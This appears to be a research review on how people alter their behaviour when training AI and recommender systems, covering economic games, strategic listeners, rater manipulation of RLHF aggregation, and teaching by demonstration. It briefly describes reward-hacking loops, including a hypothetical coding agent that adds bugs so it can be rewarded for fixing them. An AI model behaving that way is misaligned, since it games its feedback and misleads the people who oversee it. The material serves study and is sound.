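Klockmann and colleagues estimated how much weight a typical dictator gives to the receiver's payoff. When the dictator was the better-off player, the weight was 0.39 for sole trainers and 0.25 for those supplying 1% of the data. The rest of the weight went to the dictator's own payoff. These weights imply that a typical sole trainer would give up €1 if the receiver gained more than about €1.54 (0.61 / 0.39, calculated before rounding), while a trainer supplying 1% of the data would need the receiver to gain nearly €3.

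The researchers obtained these weights from the same kind of choice model that engineers use for reward models. The model attributes the whole change to what dictators value. An engineer who fitted it to the pooled data would conclude that people care less about others, when only the number of people supplying the data had changed.

The last two rows of the table are similar. If selfishness rose steadily as influence fell, the dictators who supplied half of the data should have been midway between the sole trainers and the 1% group, at around 73%, but they were at 80%. Their data also helped to determine an extra payment to an earlier pair, so they were more selfish than the sole trainers even though they affected more people. Having one other trainer seems to be enough of an excuse to be selfish. But the groups are too small to settle this, and chance could account for the gap between 73%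 and 80%.

Klockmann and colleagues also asked dictators to predict what an algorithm trained on other dictators would choose. Those who expected more selfishness from others had usually been more selfish themselves. This link was strong among people who trained the algorithm for a different pair, but not statistically significant among those who supplied 1% of the data. The researchers suggest that people who know their data hardly count don't need to excuse themselves by believing others are selfish. That may read too much into the figures, since the difference in the strength of the link between the two groups could be due to chance. Dictators also made their predictions after their choices, when the selfish ones may have found it comforting to think that everyone is like them.

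### Pleasing the researcher

Philip Payne, a professor of medicine at Washington University, commenting on Treiman's research for GovTech, called the effect of observation "an age-old problem in research". Participants may want to look good to an observer, or they may want to help the study succeed. Removing the webcam icon, as Treiman and colleagues did in 2024, mainly addresses the first motive. The participants still knew that the study was about training an AI, and most people would guess that researchers who mention AI training next to an unfair offer are interested in fairness.

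The Frankfurt experiments are less open to either objection. In the study of future pairs, participants joined a video meeting with their cameras off and played under random codes. Every group played under these conditions, so the feeling of being watched can't explain why some groups were more generous than others. Each participant also saw only one version of the rules and couldn't know what the researchers were varying.

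Experimenter demand would have been most likely to influence the dictators who learned that their data would affect a future pair. The instructions practically invited them to be considerate, yet they were no more generous than the sole trainers. It is also hard to believe that participants supplying 1% of the data guessed that the researchers were hoping for selfishness.

The most useful evidence for the ultimatum game comes from participants in Treiman and colleagues' 2026 consent study who agreed to AI training without reading the details. They had just answered a question about AI training, so they knew what the researchers were interested in, but this alone did not make them stricter. Participants who read the details were stricter, though they may also have been keener to help the researchers.

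Researchers could measure the influence directly by telling some trainers that they expect people to accept more offers when training an AI, and telling others that they expect people to reject more. The difference between the two groups would show how much a wish to oblige can change people's answers, and whether it could produce an effect as large as the awareness effect.

### Comparing the two research programmes

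The two sets of results seem at first to conflict. Treiman and colleagues find that people behave differently when an AI will learn from them, even if only strangers will encounter it. Klockmann and colleagues find that telling people that strangers will encounter the AI does not change their behaviour.

But the two teams made different comparisons. Treiman's control group heard nothing about training, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of knowing about it. All the Frankfurt participants knew that an algorithm was learning from them, and the researchers state that they were not investigating awareness. This includes the group they call the baseline, so its 66% can't be used to estimate what people choose when they don't know they are training an AI. Knowing that an AI is learning could have a large effect even if also knowing that it will serve a future pair adds very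 little.

Connecting the two programmes would require running the Frankfurt game with an additional group who make the 30 choices and never hear of an algorithm. Without that group, there is only an indirect clue. People who are worse off than their partner usually don't want to give the partner even more. But the sole trainers in Frankfurt, and the dictators who trained the algorithm for a different pair, put a slightly positive weight on the receiver's payoff even when the receiver was ahead, which Klockmann and colleagues call unusual. In the two groups who shared the training, the weight was slightly negative.

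Having sole charge of an AI's training may have made people more generous than usual, and sharing the job may have returned them to roughly their ordinary behaviour. This would fit the awareness effect well, but it remains a conjecture because it rests on a comparison with other experiments that used different participants and payoffs.

If responsibility matters as much as the Frankfurt results suggest, the size of the awareness effect in the ultimatum game should depend on how many other trainers participants imagine. Somebody who pictures an AI built from their own 24 answers has more reason to be strict than somebody who pictures a database with thousands of contributors. Treiman and colleagues could test this by telling participants how many trainers there are. If participants are instead reacting purely intuitively to insulting offers, the number should make no difference.

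The games differ in other ways that might matter. Refusing an unfair offer destroys money and punishes the proposer, while giving in the dictator game transfers money to someone who has done nothing wrong. The Frankfurt participants also played for more money, earning around €13 to €14 on average, whereas refusing an offer in the 2023 ultimatum game experiments cost almost nothing.

### Data from very many people

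A person who presses the thumbs-up button in a chat assistant contributes far less than 1% of the training data. If the Frankfurt pattern holds outside the laboratory, such people will feel little responsibility for what the AI learns, even when they know it is learning from them. Klockmann and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because drawing on more people makes the training more democratic but also tends to make each person's contribution more selfish.

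Whether this spoils the data depends on what the designer is trying to record. Treiman's example in GovTech is a driver who takes special care because a self-driving car is learning from the trip. A car trained on such trips might stop at short yellow lights in a city like St. Louis, where other drivers expect it to keep going. If the same driver knows that the car learns from a million people, he may not bother to change how he drives. The data would then include more inconsiderate driving but be closer to how people actually drive. Diluting each person's influence could therefore help a designer who wants to record baseline preferences, but it is a problem for one who wants the AI to learn from people at their most considerate.

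The laboratory evidence for this argument is limited. The group supplying 1% of the data had 29 members, drawn from a pool of students, many of them in economics. When the researchers controlled for age, gender, field and length of study, the differences between groups were significant only at the more lenient 10% level. The instructions also stated each person's weight in the training as a percentage. Companies rarely tell users anything so precise, and users may greatly overestimate or underestimate their influence. The researchers did not test shares below 1%, but if sharing the training with one other person already has the full effect, reducing someone's share from a hundredth to a millionth may make little further difference.

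A larger problem is that most feedback tasks have no selfish option. Unlike a dictator who chooses X and so takes money from a particular person, a rater who prefers one explanation of a tax rule to another takes nothing from anybody. The nearest equivalent for raters is probably saving effort, for example by choosing the answer that looks better at a glance without checking whether it is correct. Dilution might therefore make raters more careless, but the Frankfurt experiments did not measure the quality of anyone's work.

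Some people who supply training data are much closer to being the sole trainer than to being one of a hundred. A specialist may write a large share of the examples for a narrow skill. When a video service bases a person's recommendations mostly on their own viewing, that person has a lot of influence over the recommendations and can see the results the next evening.

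## How do people steer a system that learns from them?

If someone's recommendations depend mostly on their own viewing, they have a reason to think about what each click will teach the service. *Strategic behaviour* means making choices to influence what a learning system will do later. Refusing $2 so that an AI will learn to be fair is one example, but people usually steer for more ordinary reasons, such as to get better songs, fewer adverts for shoes, or an assistant that agrees with them.

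### Naive and strategic users

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each recommendation in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. A strategic user chooses the responses they expect, given their beliefs about the algorithm, to bring the most enjoyment over this recommendation and all later ones.

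Suppose a streaming service plays a sentimental ballad to a woman who likes them. Hearing it is worth 6 points of enjoyment to her, and skipping it is worth 0. She only wants to hear one ballad, so a second would be worth 1 point, while a song from her usual mix would be worth 9. She believes that the service will play another ballad if she listens to this one, and her usual mix if she skips it.

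Play: 6 + 1 = 7

Skip: 0 + 9 = 9

A naive user plays the ballad, because 6 is more than 0. A strategic user skips it, and the service records a dislike for a song she likes. If she planned to stop listening after this song, she would play the ballad too, because there would be no next song to influence.

Her decision depends on p, how likely she thinks it is that playing this ballad will bring another. If she plays it, she can expect to lose 8p points on the next song, so skipping is better only if p is above 75%. If the choice affected the next ten songs in the same way, she could expect to lose 80p points, and skipping would be better even if p were only 8%. We should therefore expect more steering on services that people use every day.

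Her beliefs about the algorithm also determine how she steers. If she thinks it counts only likes, she can play the ballad to the end without pressing the like button, and expect 6 + 9 = 15 points. Two listeners with identical tastes but different beliefs would then leave opposite records of the same song, whether or not either belief is right.

### The music player experiment

A naive user should behave the same way whatever they believe about the algorithm, and whether or not they expect more recommendations. Cen and colleagues tested both predictions with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme values.

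The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Everyone then listened for two five-minute sessions, and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. For the first session, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, they repeated these instructions to one group, told another that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told a third that it would give more weight to how long they listened.

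In fact, the player drew songs at random in both sessions, from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres. On a real service, people who behave differently soon hear different songs, and those songs could be causing the difference in behaviour.

On average, people who were told that likes mattered gave a like or dislike to 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who were told that listening time mattered. That is 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. People who were given no description fell in between.

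Expecting personal recommendations also led participants to like or dislike 3.6 more songs than the others did, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information, as a strategic user would.

The experiment measures the effect of having a personal stake. It doesn't measure the awareness effect, because both groups knew that someone was learning from their behaviour. In the ultimatum game, people training an AI for themselves behaved much like people training one for others, so personal stakes may matter more for choices about music than for choices about fairness.

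Engagement can rise without people enjoying the music more, even if all their feedback is honest. Someone who presses the like button for 12 songs instead of 6 may like all 12. Cen and colleagues describe a company that tests a new algorithm, sees more likes, and concludes that users prefer it, when those users are pressing the button more often to push a worse algorithm in a better direction.

### Were participants just being obliging?

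A participant who hears that the algorithm uses likes might take this as a request to press "like". Cen and colleagues argue that such experimenter demand can't explain their results.

Their best evidence comes from the people who expected recommendations. Each participant heard only one account of the study's purpose, which gave no hint that the researchers were counting clicks on controls such as "pause" and "back". Yet those expecting recommendations made 6.9 more of these clicks, which is hard to explain as an attempt to do what the researchers wanted. Frequent users of music services also responded more strongly to the prospect of recommendations than occasional users did (4.7 additional likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5, p = 0.03), which makes sense if they wanted better music.

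The researchers also point to changes in behaviour that the descriptions did not mention. People who were told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people who were told nothing. But a participant trying to please the researchers could infer that likes matter less if listening time matters more. People who were told about likes also varied their listening time less from song to song. The researchers call this difference statistically significant in the paper's discussion, but in the results section they report p = 0.06 and treat it as only suggestive.

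The argument from age is weaker still. The researchers write that younger participants who expected recommendations used more early skips and fewer likes while older ones did the opposite, and that a general wish to please would not explain this difference. But in their own figures, both age groups used the like and dislike buttons more, by 2.7 songs among younger participants and 4.4 among older ones. The age groups differed significantly only in early skips (5.6 more among younger participants and 1.3 more among older ones, p = 0.03).

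Another result fits the strategic explanation less well. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that hearing that likes matter affected people more when they were about to receive recommendations, which they call surprising. If people press "like" to get good recommendations, the effect should be largest then. They suggest that participants who expected no recommendations may still have planned ahead out of a habit learned on their own accounts. Those participants could equally have been trying to help. The experiment is good evidence that people steer when they expect to benefit, but it doesn't establish why the descriptions changed their behaviour.

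### Steering on real services

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described doing so on their own accounts, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, and the share it labelled strategic varied across them with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also included examples of steering, which may have prompted people to think of one.

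One participant said they hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others didn't like songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. Some kept several YouTube accounts, and one sometimes left the room with videos playing, to remain unpredictable. Some used private browsing, which leaves true records out of the data, whereas a thumbs-up for a hated song adds a false one.

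*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) includes a survey of 591 people about TikTok and Netflix. Of the 234 who used TikTok, 53% said they rate content to see more or less like it, as did 54% of the 392 who used Netflix. The survey counts this as strategic, but it is the intended use of a thumbs-up button, and someone who presses it for a film they love is answering honestly. A better sign of changed behaviour is that 51% of TikTok users and 31% of Netflix users said they scroll past unwanted items faster than they otherwise would, or change how they treat other content. Insincere approval was rarer, with 11% of TikTok users and 7% of Netflix users saying they watch or like things they don't particularly like, out of politeness or to support the creator.

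Recommender systems also use one person's behaviour to predict what similar people will enjoy, so users can steer the system on behalf of others. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 people in the United States. To shape their own recommendations, 68 had deliberately interacted with content and 62 had deliberately avoided it. Thirty-two had done one or the other to influence what other people see, for instance to help a small creator or to stop a misleading news story from spreading.

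False records of this kind can improve a system. Fedorova and colleagues prove that when an algorithm has learned too little about a minority's tastes, other users can sometimes improve the minority's recommendations, without harming their own, by engaging with niche items they don't care for. They simulated this with data from the book site Goodreads by adding niche titles to the records of 80% of the readers who mostly liked popular books. Readers of niche books received much better recommendations, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

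### Why raters might exaggerate

A chat assistant learns from many raters, and those who disagree about how it should behave compete for influence. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues use a small example to explain why this encourages exaggeration. A similar example follows.

Three raters score an answer from 0 to 100. They think it deserves 30, 60 and 70, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own. If the engineers take the mean, honest scores give 53.3. The first rater can lower this to 43.3 by reporting 0 instead of 30. If the second rater then reports 80 and the third 100, the mean rises to 60. That is exactly what the second rater wants, and the other two can't exaggerate any further because they are already at the ends of the scale. None of the three recorded scores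 now matches what the rater thinks.

If the engineers take the median, or middle score, honest reports give 60. The median stays at 60 if the first rater reports 0 instead. That rater wants a lower result but can change the median only by reporting more than 60, which raises it. Likewise, the third rater wants a higher result but can only lower it.

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do. The median is strategyproof in this example, provided that each rater only wants a final score near their honest score. However, the median ignores how strongly people disagree. If the first rater honestly scored the answer 0 because it contained a dangerous mistake that the others had missed, the median would still be 60.

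Raters who choose between two answers can't exaggerate a score, but they can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they naturally would. A rater who would honestly pick one kind of answer 70% of the time will appear to prefer it much more strongly if they decide to pick it every time. A naturally decisive rater will give the same impression without trying to steer the system.

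Raters can still gain by misreporting their preferences when everyone's comparisons are pooled. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that ordinary RLHF in effect combines raters' preferences by a Borda count, a voting system in which each option earns points for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Voters can help their favourite option by ranking a strong rival last, even if they quite like that rival.

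### What one strategic rater can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that each rater gives a fixed weight to every feature of an answer, positive for features they like and negative for those they dislike. The engineers estimate these weights from each rater's comparisons and try to train a model that satisfies raters as much as possible on average.

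The paper proves that raters can manipulate existing methods. In one of its examples, with features invented here for illustration, the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, total satisfaction is 1 for A and 3/4 for B, so A wins. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A appears to be worth 0 to them. Its apparent total falls to 1/2, and B wins. The first rater's real satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second rater's falls from 1/2 to 0.

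In the worst case, a single strategic rater can ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose nine raters would each get 1 point from an accurate style of answer. A tenth cares only about British spelling, and only slightly. Another style has British spelling and many exclamation marks, but is useless to the other nine. Nobody cares about exclamation marks, but if the tenth rater claims to value them at 10 points, this style wins by 10 points to 9, and the nine lose the accurate answers so that the tenth can get a trivial improvement.

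Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a case like this can destroy almost all the available satisfaction. Their proof covers one method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, and a contrived set of preferences. The trick works because the method lets one rater claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined.

Ruling out manipulation completely can also leave raters much less satisfied overall. With k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one where nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s. In its simplest form, the theorem is that a strategyproof voting rule with more than two possible outcomes must always choose one particular voter's favourite. Suppose there are ten voters, and this voter's favourite answer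 is worth 1 point to them and nothing to the others, while a second answer is worth almost 1 point to everyone. The rule must choose the favourite, for a total of 1 point instead of nearly 10.

### A median rule and its price

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a rule that is only approximately strategyproof, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). The engineers estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, with a margin of error. For each feature, they take the median weight across raters instead of the average. The margins of error allow a range of possible medians, so the engineers score each candidate model using the medians that give it the lowest score, then choose the model whose lowest score is highest.

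The most a rater can gain by misreporting is then roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit, provided they cover the whole range of things the model might learn to do. The paper also shows that the trained model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

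The rule avoids the 1/k limit only under the additional assumption that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. It must be possible, for example, to make an answer shorter without making it less thorough, but real features often conflict.

The rule also needs a lot of data. Part of the limit on lost satisfaction is proportional to k√(d/n). With ten times as many raters, each rater would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep this part constant. The engineers would also have to know who made each comparison.

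Strong minority preferences are a further problem, because the guarantee relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of raters grows. This is reasonable if tastes are spread evenly around the average, but can fail otherwise. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike warmth, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% like it a lot, with a weight of 1. The average is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the rule will favour cold answers however many raters take part.

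In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse two simpler rules that are strategyproof, meaning that raters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. Under one, raters vote on each question separately and only the direction of each vote counts, so exaggeration has no effect. Under the other, the engineers pick one rater at random and follow that person's preferences. These results assume that raters report their preferences directly, and do not address how to estimate them from noisy choices.

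### Do paid raters and chatbot users steer?

The theorems show what raters could gain by misreporting, but not whether they try to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Such warnings are easier to find than measurements of how paid raters behave.

An ordinary rater has little to gain by trying to steer the system. Suppose 100 raters each pick answer A over answer B 70% of the time. If one of them starts always picking A, A's overall share rises to 70.3%, and the estimated reward gap rises from 0.85 to 0.86. Raters may also not know what the others chose or how the company will combine their answers. Conitzer and colleagues note that such ignorance can reduce the incentive to manipulate, but warn that designers often can't count on it. If the company checks raters against each other, someone who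 misreports may even lose the work.

Organised groups have a better chance of steering a system. If 20 of the 100 raters always picked A, the estimated gap would rise to 1.15. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations, within a day of its release because users had got it to post racist messages. Some of these posts repeated what users had told it to repeat, so Tay is only partly an example of people training a system.

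Chatbot users have a more personal reason to change what they share, because their conversations may contain things they don't want a company to keep. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) did not, on average, expect their chats to stay private, and they worried about AI misusing personal information. These concerns may not make people write more guardedly, because the study used hypothetical situations and people seem to behave quite differently when actually talking to a chatbot.

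In an experiment in *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with an interview chatbot. Oversharing was common, but participants revealed less identifying information when they could edit the transcript afterwards with an AI's help. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a student had told ChatGPT about fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend.

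These studies are about privacy in general and don't isolate the effect of knowing that a chat will train an AI. The closest evidence is the 2026 consent study by Treiman and colleagues, in which agreeing to AI training changed little unless people read the details, which many chatbot users probably never do.

A direct test would randomly show some users a notice that their conversation will train an AI, and others a notice that it won't. Researchers could then compare what people ask, how much personal detail they include and how often they press the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They would also need to count the people who leave, because users who object to training may opt out or take their questions elsewhere. This would change the data even if everyone who stayed wrote as before.

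## Can deliberate teaching tell an AI more than ordinary behaviour?

When people change their choices to teach an AI, those choices can show what they want at least as clearly as their ordinary ones. A driving instructor demonstrating a lane change turns her head much further than she needs to, so that the pupil notices her checking the mirror. She doesn't drive like this on her own, but the exaggeration makes the lesson clearer. People who refuse an offer of $2 while an AI is learning may be doing something similar. Their refusals overstate how often they would turn down such an offer in ordinary life, but show more clearly that they consider it unfair.

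Most research on deliberate teaching concerns demonstrations. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm observes what a person does and works out which rewards would explain it. The standard versions assume that the person is doing the task as well as they can, with no thought for the observer.

### Doing a task and showing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) examined how people's behaviour changes when they teach. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals, and all of them were told where the reward was. One group earned a bonus for reaching it, while the other earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. The researchers recruited 60 participants online and analysed 59.

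Every successful path ended at the goal, so even a careless route eventually revealed it. People showing the task still tended to choose routes that ruled out the other goals. For two of the goals, they arrived from the more revealing direction an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people doing the task (p < 0.001). For the third goal, the researchers' model predicted no difference, but people showing the task swerved more on the way. They may have been trying to signal that they were heading straight for it.

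In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, and participants knew which of the eight possible combinations applied. People in the showing group also earned whatever points an observer later won on a different grid. They made detours over safe tiles and walked back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only doing the task.

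Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the rewards more accurately from the people who were showing, although it could not account for their teaching.

Teaching carried little penalty in this experiment. Participants lost no points for stepping on safe tiles, and the two groups won about as many points on their own grids (p = 0.80). A driver who made detours to teach a car, however, would lose time. Participants also believed they were teaching another person, so they might have behaved differently with a machine.

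### One route, two conclusions

A learner that expects to be taught can infer more from the same behaviour. For example, a person walks across a grid three squares wide and two deep, from the bottom left square to a gate at the bottom right. The middle square of the top row is grass, and the other squares are pavement. The person's goal is either to reach the gate, or to reach it without stepping on the grass. The straight route takes two steps and fits both goals. A detour over the grass takes four steps and fits only the first goal.

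Suppose the two goals are equally likely at first and these are the only routes. Someone who just wants to reach the gate and doesn't mind the grass takes the straight route 90% of the time and walks over the grass the other 10%. Someone avoiding the grass always takes the straight route.

A *literal learner* assumes that the person is just doing the task. Bayes' rule weights each goal by how likely it would make the observed route. After the straight route, this gives

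P(grass is fine) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

The literal learner started at 0.5, so it has learned almost nothing. If the person had taken the detour, the answer would have been 1.

A *teaching-aware learner* assumes that the person chooses a route for what it will convey to a literal learner. In the simplest version of Ho and colleagues' model, a teacher picks each route in proportion to the probability that a literal learner would then give to the true goal. If the grass is fine, that probability is 0.47 after the straight route and 1 after the detour. The teacher therefore goes straight with a probability of 0.47 / 1.47 ≈ 0.32 and takes the detour otherwise. A teacher who wants to keep off the grass always goes straight. After the straight route, the teaching-aware learner concludes

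P(grass is fine) = (0.5 × 0.32) / (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.24

The same two steps now make it 76% likely that the person wants to avoid the grass, compared with 53% for the literal learner. The extra information comes from the detour onto the grass that the person didn't take, because a teacher who was happy to walk on the grass would probably have taken it.

### Why efficient demonstrations can be poor lessons

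People may have a good reason to depart from their baseline preference when they teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both score points according to the person's preferences, which only the person knows. Both therefore gain when the person teaches the robot those preferences.

In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot observes. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 points and a staple at 0.51. If they ignored what the robot would learn, they would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that took this choice literally would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes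 one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The person gives up 0.02 points during the lesson and gains 4.1 afterwards. The robot serves them better because the recorded choice differs from the one they would have made without trying to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated 500 sets of preferences in a navigation task. An ordinary learning algorithm did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after efficient ones. The advantage depended on how reliably the algorithm expected the demonstrator to choose, which the rationality parameter b sets in the standard choice model. Teaching worked best when the expected reliability was intermediate. An algorithm that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and for one that expected perfect behaviour, many different preferences predicted the same path, so the demonstrator could not signal which was right.

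### Praise as a message

People also teach by reacting to what a learner does. An engineer can program an AI to treat praise as a reward to maximise, but the person giving the praise may only mean "yes, that was the right move".

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which one people have in mind. Participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine squares. Each dog had to follow a four-step path up the left side and along the top to a house in the corner, and keep out of the garden that filled the other four squares. After each step, participants chose a response on a scale from an electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats.

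Praising every correct step can create a loop. Suppose a teacher gives a dog 1 point for each of the first three steps along the path, 2 points for entering the house, and nothing for stepping back. Going straight home earns the dog 5 points and ends the lesson. But the dog can also stop just before the house, then step back and forward again, earning another point each time. After three of these trips it has 6 points and is still outside. If there is no time limit, a dog that cares only about points never has a reason to go in.

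The teacher could prevent the loop by taking away at least a point for each step back, or by rewarding only arrival at the house. The teacher needs neither precaution if the learner treats praise as a message that a step was correct, because such a learner gains nothing by repeating the step for more praise.

In the first experiment, participants responded to single steps by 24 different dogs. Of the 39 participants analysed, 36 created at least one profitable loop. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if a dog would find it worthwhile, given the participant's own estimate of how the dog weighs punishments against rewards.

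A trainer who wanted to provide incentives might still praise generously at first and cut back later. In the second set of experiments, participants therefore trained one dog whose performance improved over several days. After two perfect days, the dog still earned an average of 0.67 points for a six-step loop through the garden, on a scale where praise counted as 0.5 and a treat as 1. After seven perfect days in a longer version, the average was 0.19, not significantly different from zero. People reduced their praise for correct steps but didn't stop it. This fits both explanations, because a dog that knows the way needs fewer incentives and fewer messages.

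The third set of experiments is more revealing, because the dogs ran on real learning algorithms. There were three versions, one with a child instead of a dog, and in each version 180 people trained one of six algorithms. Two of the algorithms treated feedback as evidence about which actions the teacher considered correct, and people could teach them the whole task. The other four maximised reward, and they learned to stay on the path but often kept collecting praise there instead of finishing. Participants did not respond by praising them less. Yet all six algorithms could learn the task from simulated teachers that rewarded only arrival and punished mistakes.

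The experiments support the claim that people don't design incentives more strongly than the claim that they all send the same kind of message. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the researchers' model of communication predicts. Another 16 praised the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking the wrong way, so a learner that took this praise to mean "correct step" would draw the wrong conclusion. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already built algorithms that treat feedback as a message and take the trainer's teaching strategy into account, because some trainers also convey something by giving no feedback.

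Other evidence suggests that people think about punishment similarly. *Punishment* reports that people expect a punishment that carries a message but causes the offender no loss to work as well as one that causes a loss.

Chat assistants are less prone to such loops when raters judge complete answers. The risk is greater for an AI agent that receives feedback at each stage of a long task. For example, a coding agent that earned approval for every bug it fixed could get more approval by adding new bugs and then fixing them.

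### Which wrong assumption costs more?

Teaching-aware learning can go wrong when the person isn't teaching. Suppose the robot on the small grid must later decide whether to take a short cut over the grass. The short cut gains 2 points if the grass is fine and loses 1 point if it isn't, so the robot should take it whenever the probability that the grass is fine is above one third. The literal robot takes the short cut whichever route it has observed, while the teaching-aware robot takes it only after seeing the detour. The scores below are averaged over the two goals.

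| | Literal robot | Teaching-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person is just walking | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Person is teaching | 0.50 | 0.68 |

If the robot correctly assumes that the person is teaching, it scores 0.18 points more than the literal robot. If the assumption is wrong, it scores 0.40 points less, because it mistakes an ordinary walk along the pavement for a warning about the grass. With these invented numbers, the teaching-aware robot does better on average only if more than about 69% of people are teaching.

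Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that when a person and a robot share the same payoff, mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher never gives a better result than mistaking a teacher for a non-teacher. The proof has two steps. First, when the person isn't teaching, a robot that assumes they aren't is by definition making the best possible use of their behaviour, so a robot that assumes they are can't do better. Second, if the person starts teaching a robot that assumes they aren't, the result should be at least as good as before, because otherwise they would have no reason to teach. The second step is an assumption about people, and it fails if someone teaches badly.

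Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the paths from the 2016 experiment with coloured tiles. The teaching-aware robot did significantly worse when people were only doing the task than the literal robot did when people were teaching, as the proof predicts. More surprisingly, even when people were teaching, the teaching-aware robot guessed the rewards correctly slightly less often than the literal robot, although this difference was not significant.

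One reason is that not everyone who was supposed to teach did so. Only 70.0% of the people in the showing group fit the model of a teacher better than the model of someone just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The teaching-aware robot would still have beaten the literal robot at 90%, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways. The unpredicted swerves in the first 2016 experiment show how easily this can happen.

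Milli and Dragan gave the robot a model of people that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour. The model predicted people's steps much better, but the robot's guesses about the rewards did not improve. A model can predict most steps correctly and still be wrong about the few that distinguish one set of rewards from another.

These results come from one dataset of fewer than 60 people, so they can't show that teaching-aware learning generally fails. They do make the literal assumption a sensible default when nobody knows who is teaching. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue separately that communicating through demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. A company that collects clicks from strangers can't assume this understanding exists.

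### Teaching a robot that copies movements

Good teaching also depends on how the learner works. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, studied a robot arm that learns by copying demonstrated movements, without working out their goal. They first trained simulated robots on scripted demonstrations. All the demonstrations completed the task, but the robots learned far better from consistent ones. When the path, grip and timing were consistent, the robot grasped the object in 87.5% of attempts. This fell to 10% when the path varied, and to 2.5% when the grip or timing varied.

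The researchers then divided 20 novices at random into two groups of ten. Everyone moved real blocks by hand while a headset displayed a virtual robot gripper at their fingertips. One group practised 90 demonstrations with coloured guides for path, grip and speed, and the other practised 90 without them. Each person then gave 30 new demonstrations for each task without the guides, and the researchers trained a separate robot on each set.

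| Task | Practised with guides | Practised without guides |
|---|---|---|
| Practised block, before and after | 14% → 75% | 17% → 15% |
| Cube, before and after | 22% → 91% | 22% → 25% |
| Five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

The percentages are the robots' success rates. People in the second group also gave demonstrations to a robot, but practice alone did not make them better teachers. Intending to teach is evidently not enough if people don't know what helps the learner. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only ten people in each group and one type of robot. Experts had also designed the guides specifically for this algorithm.

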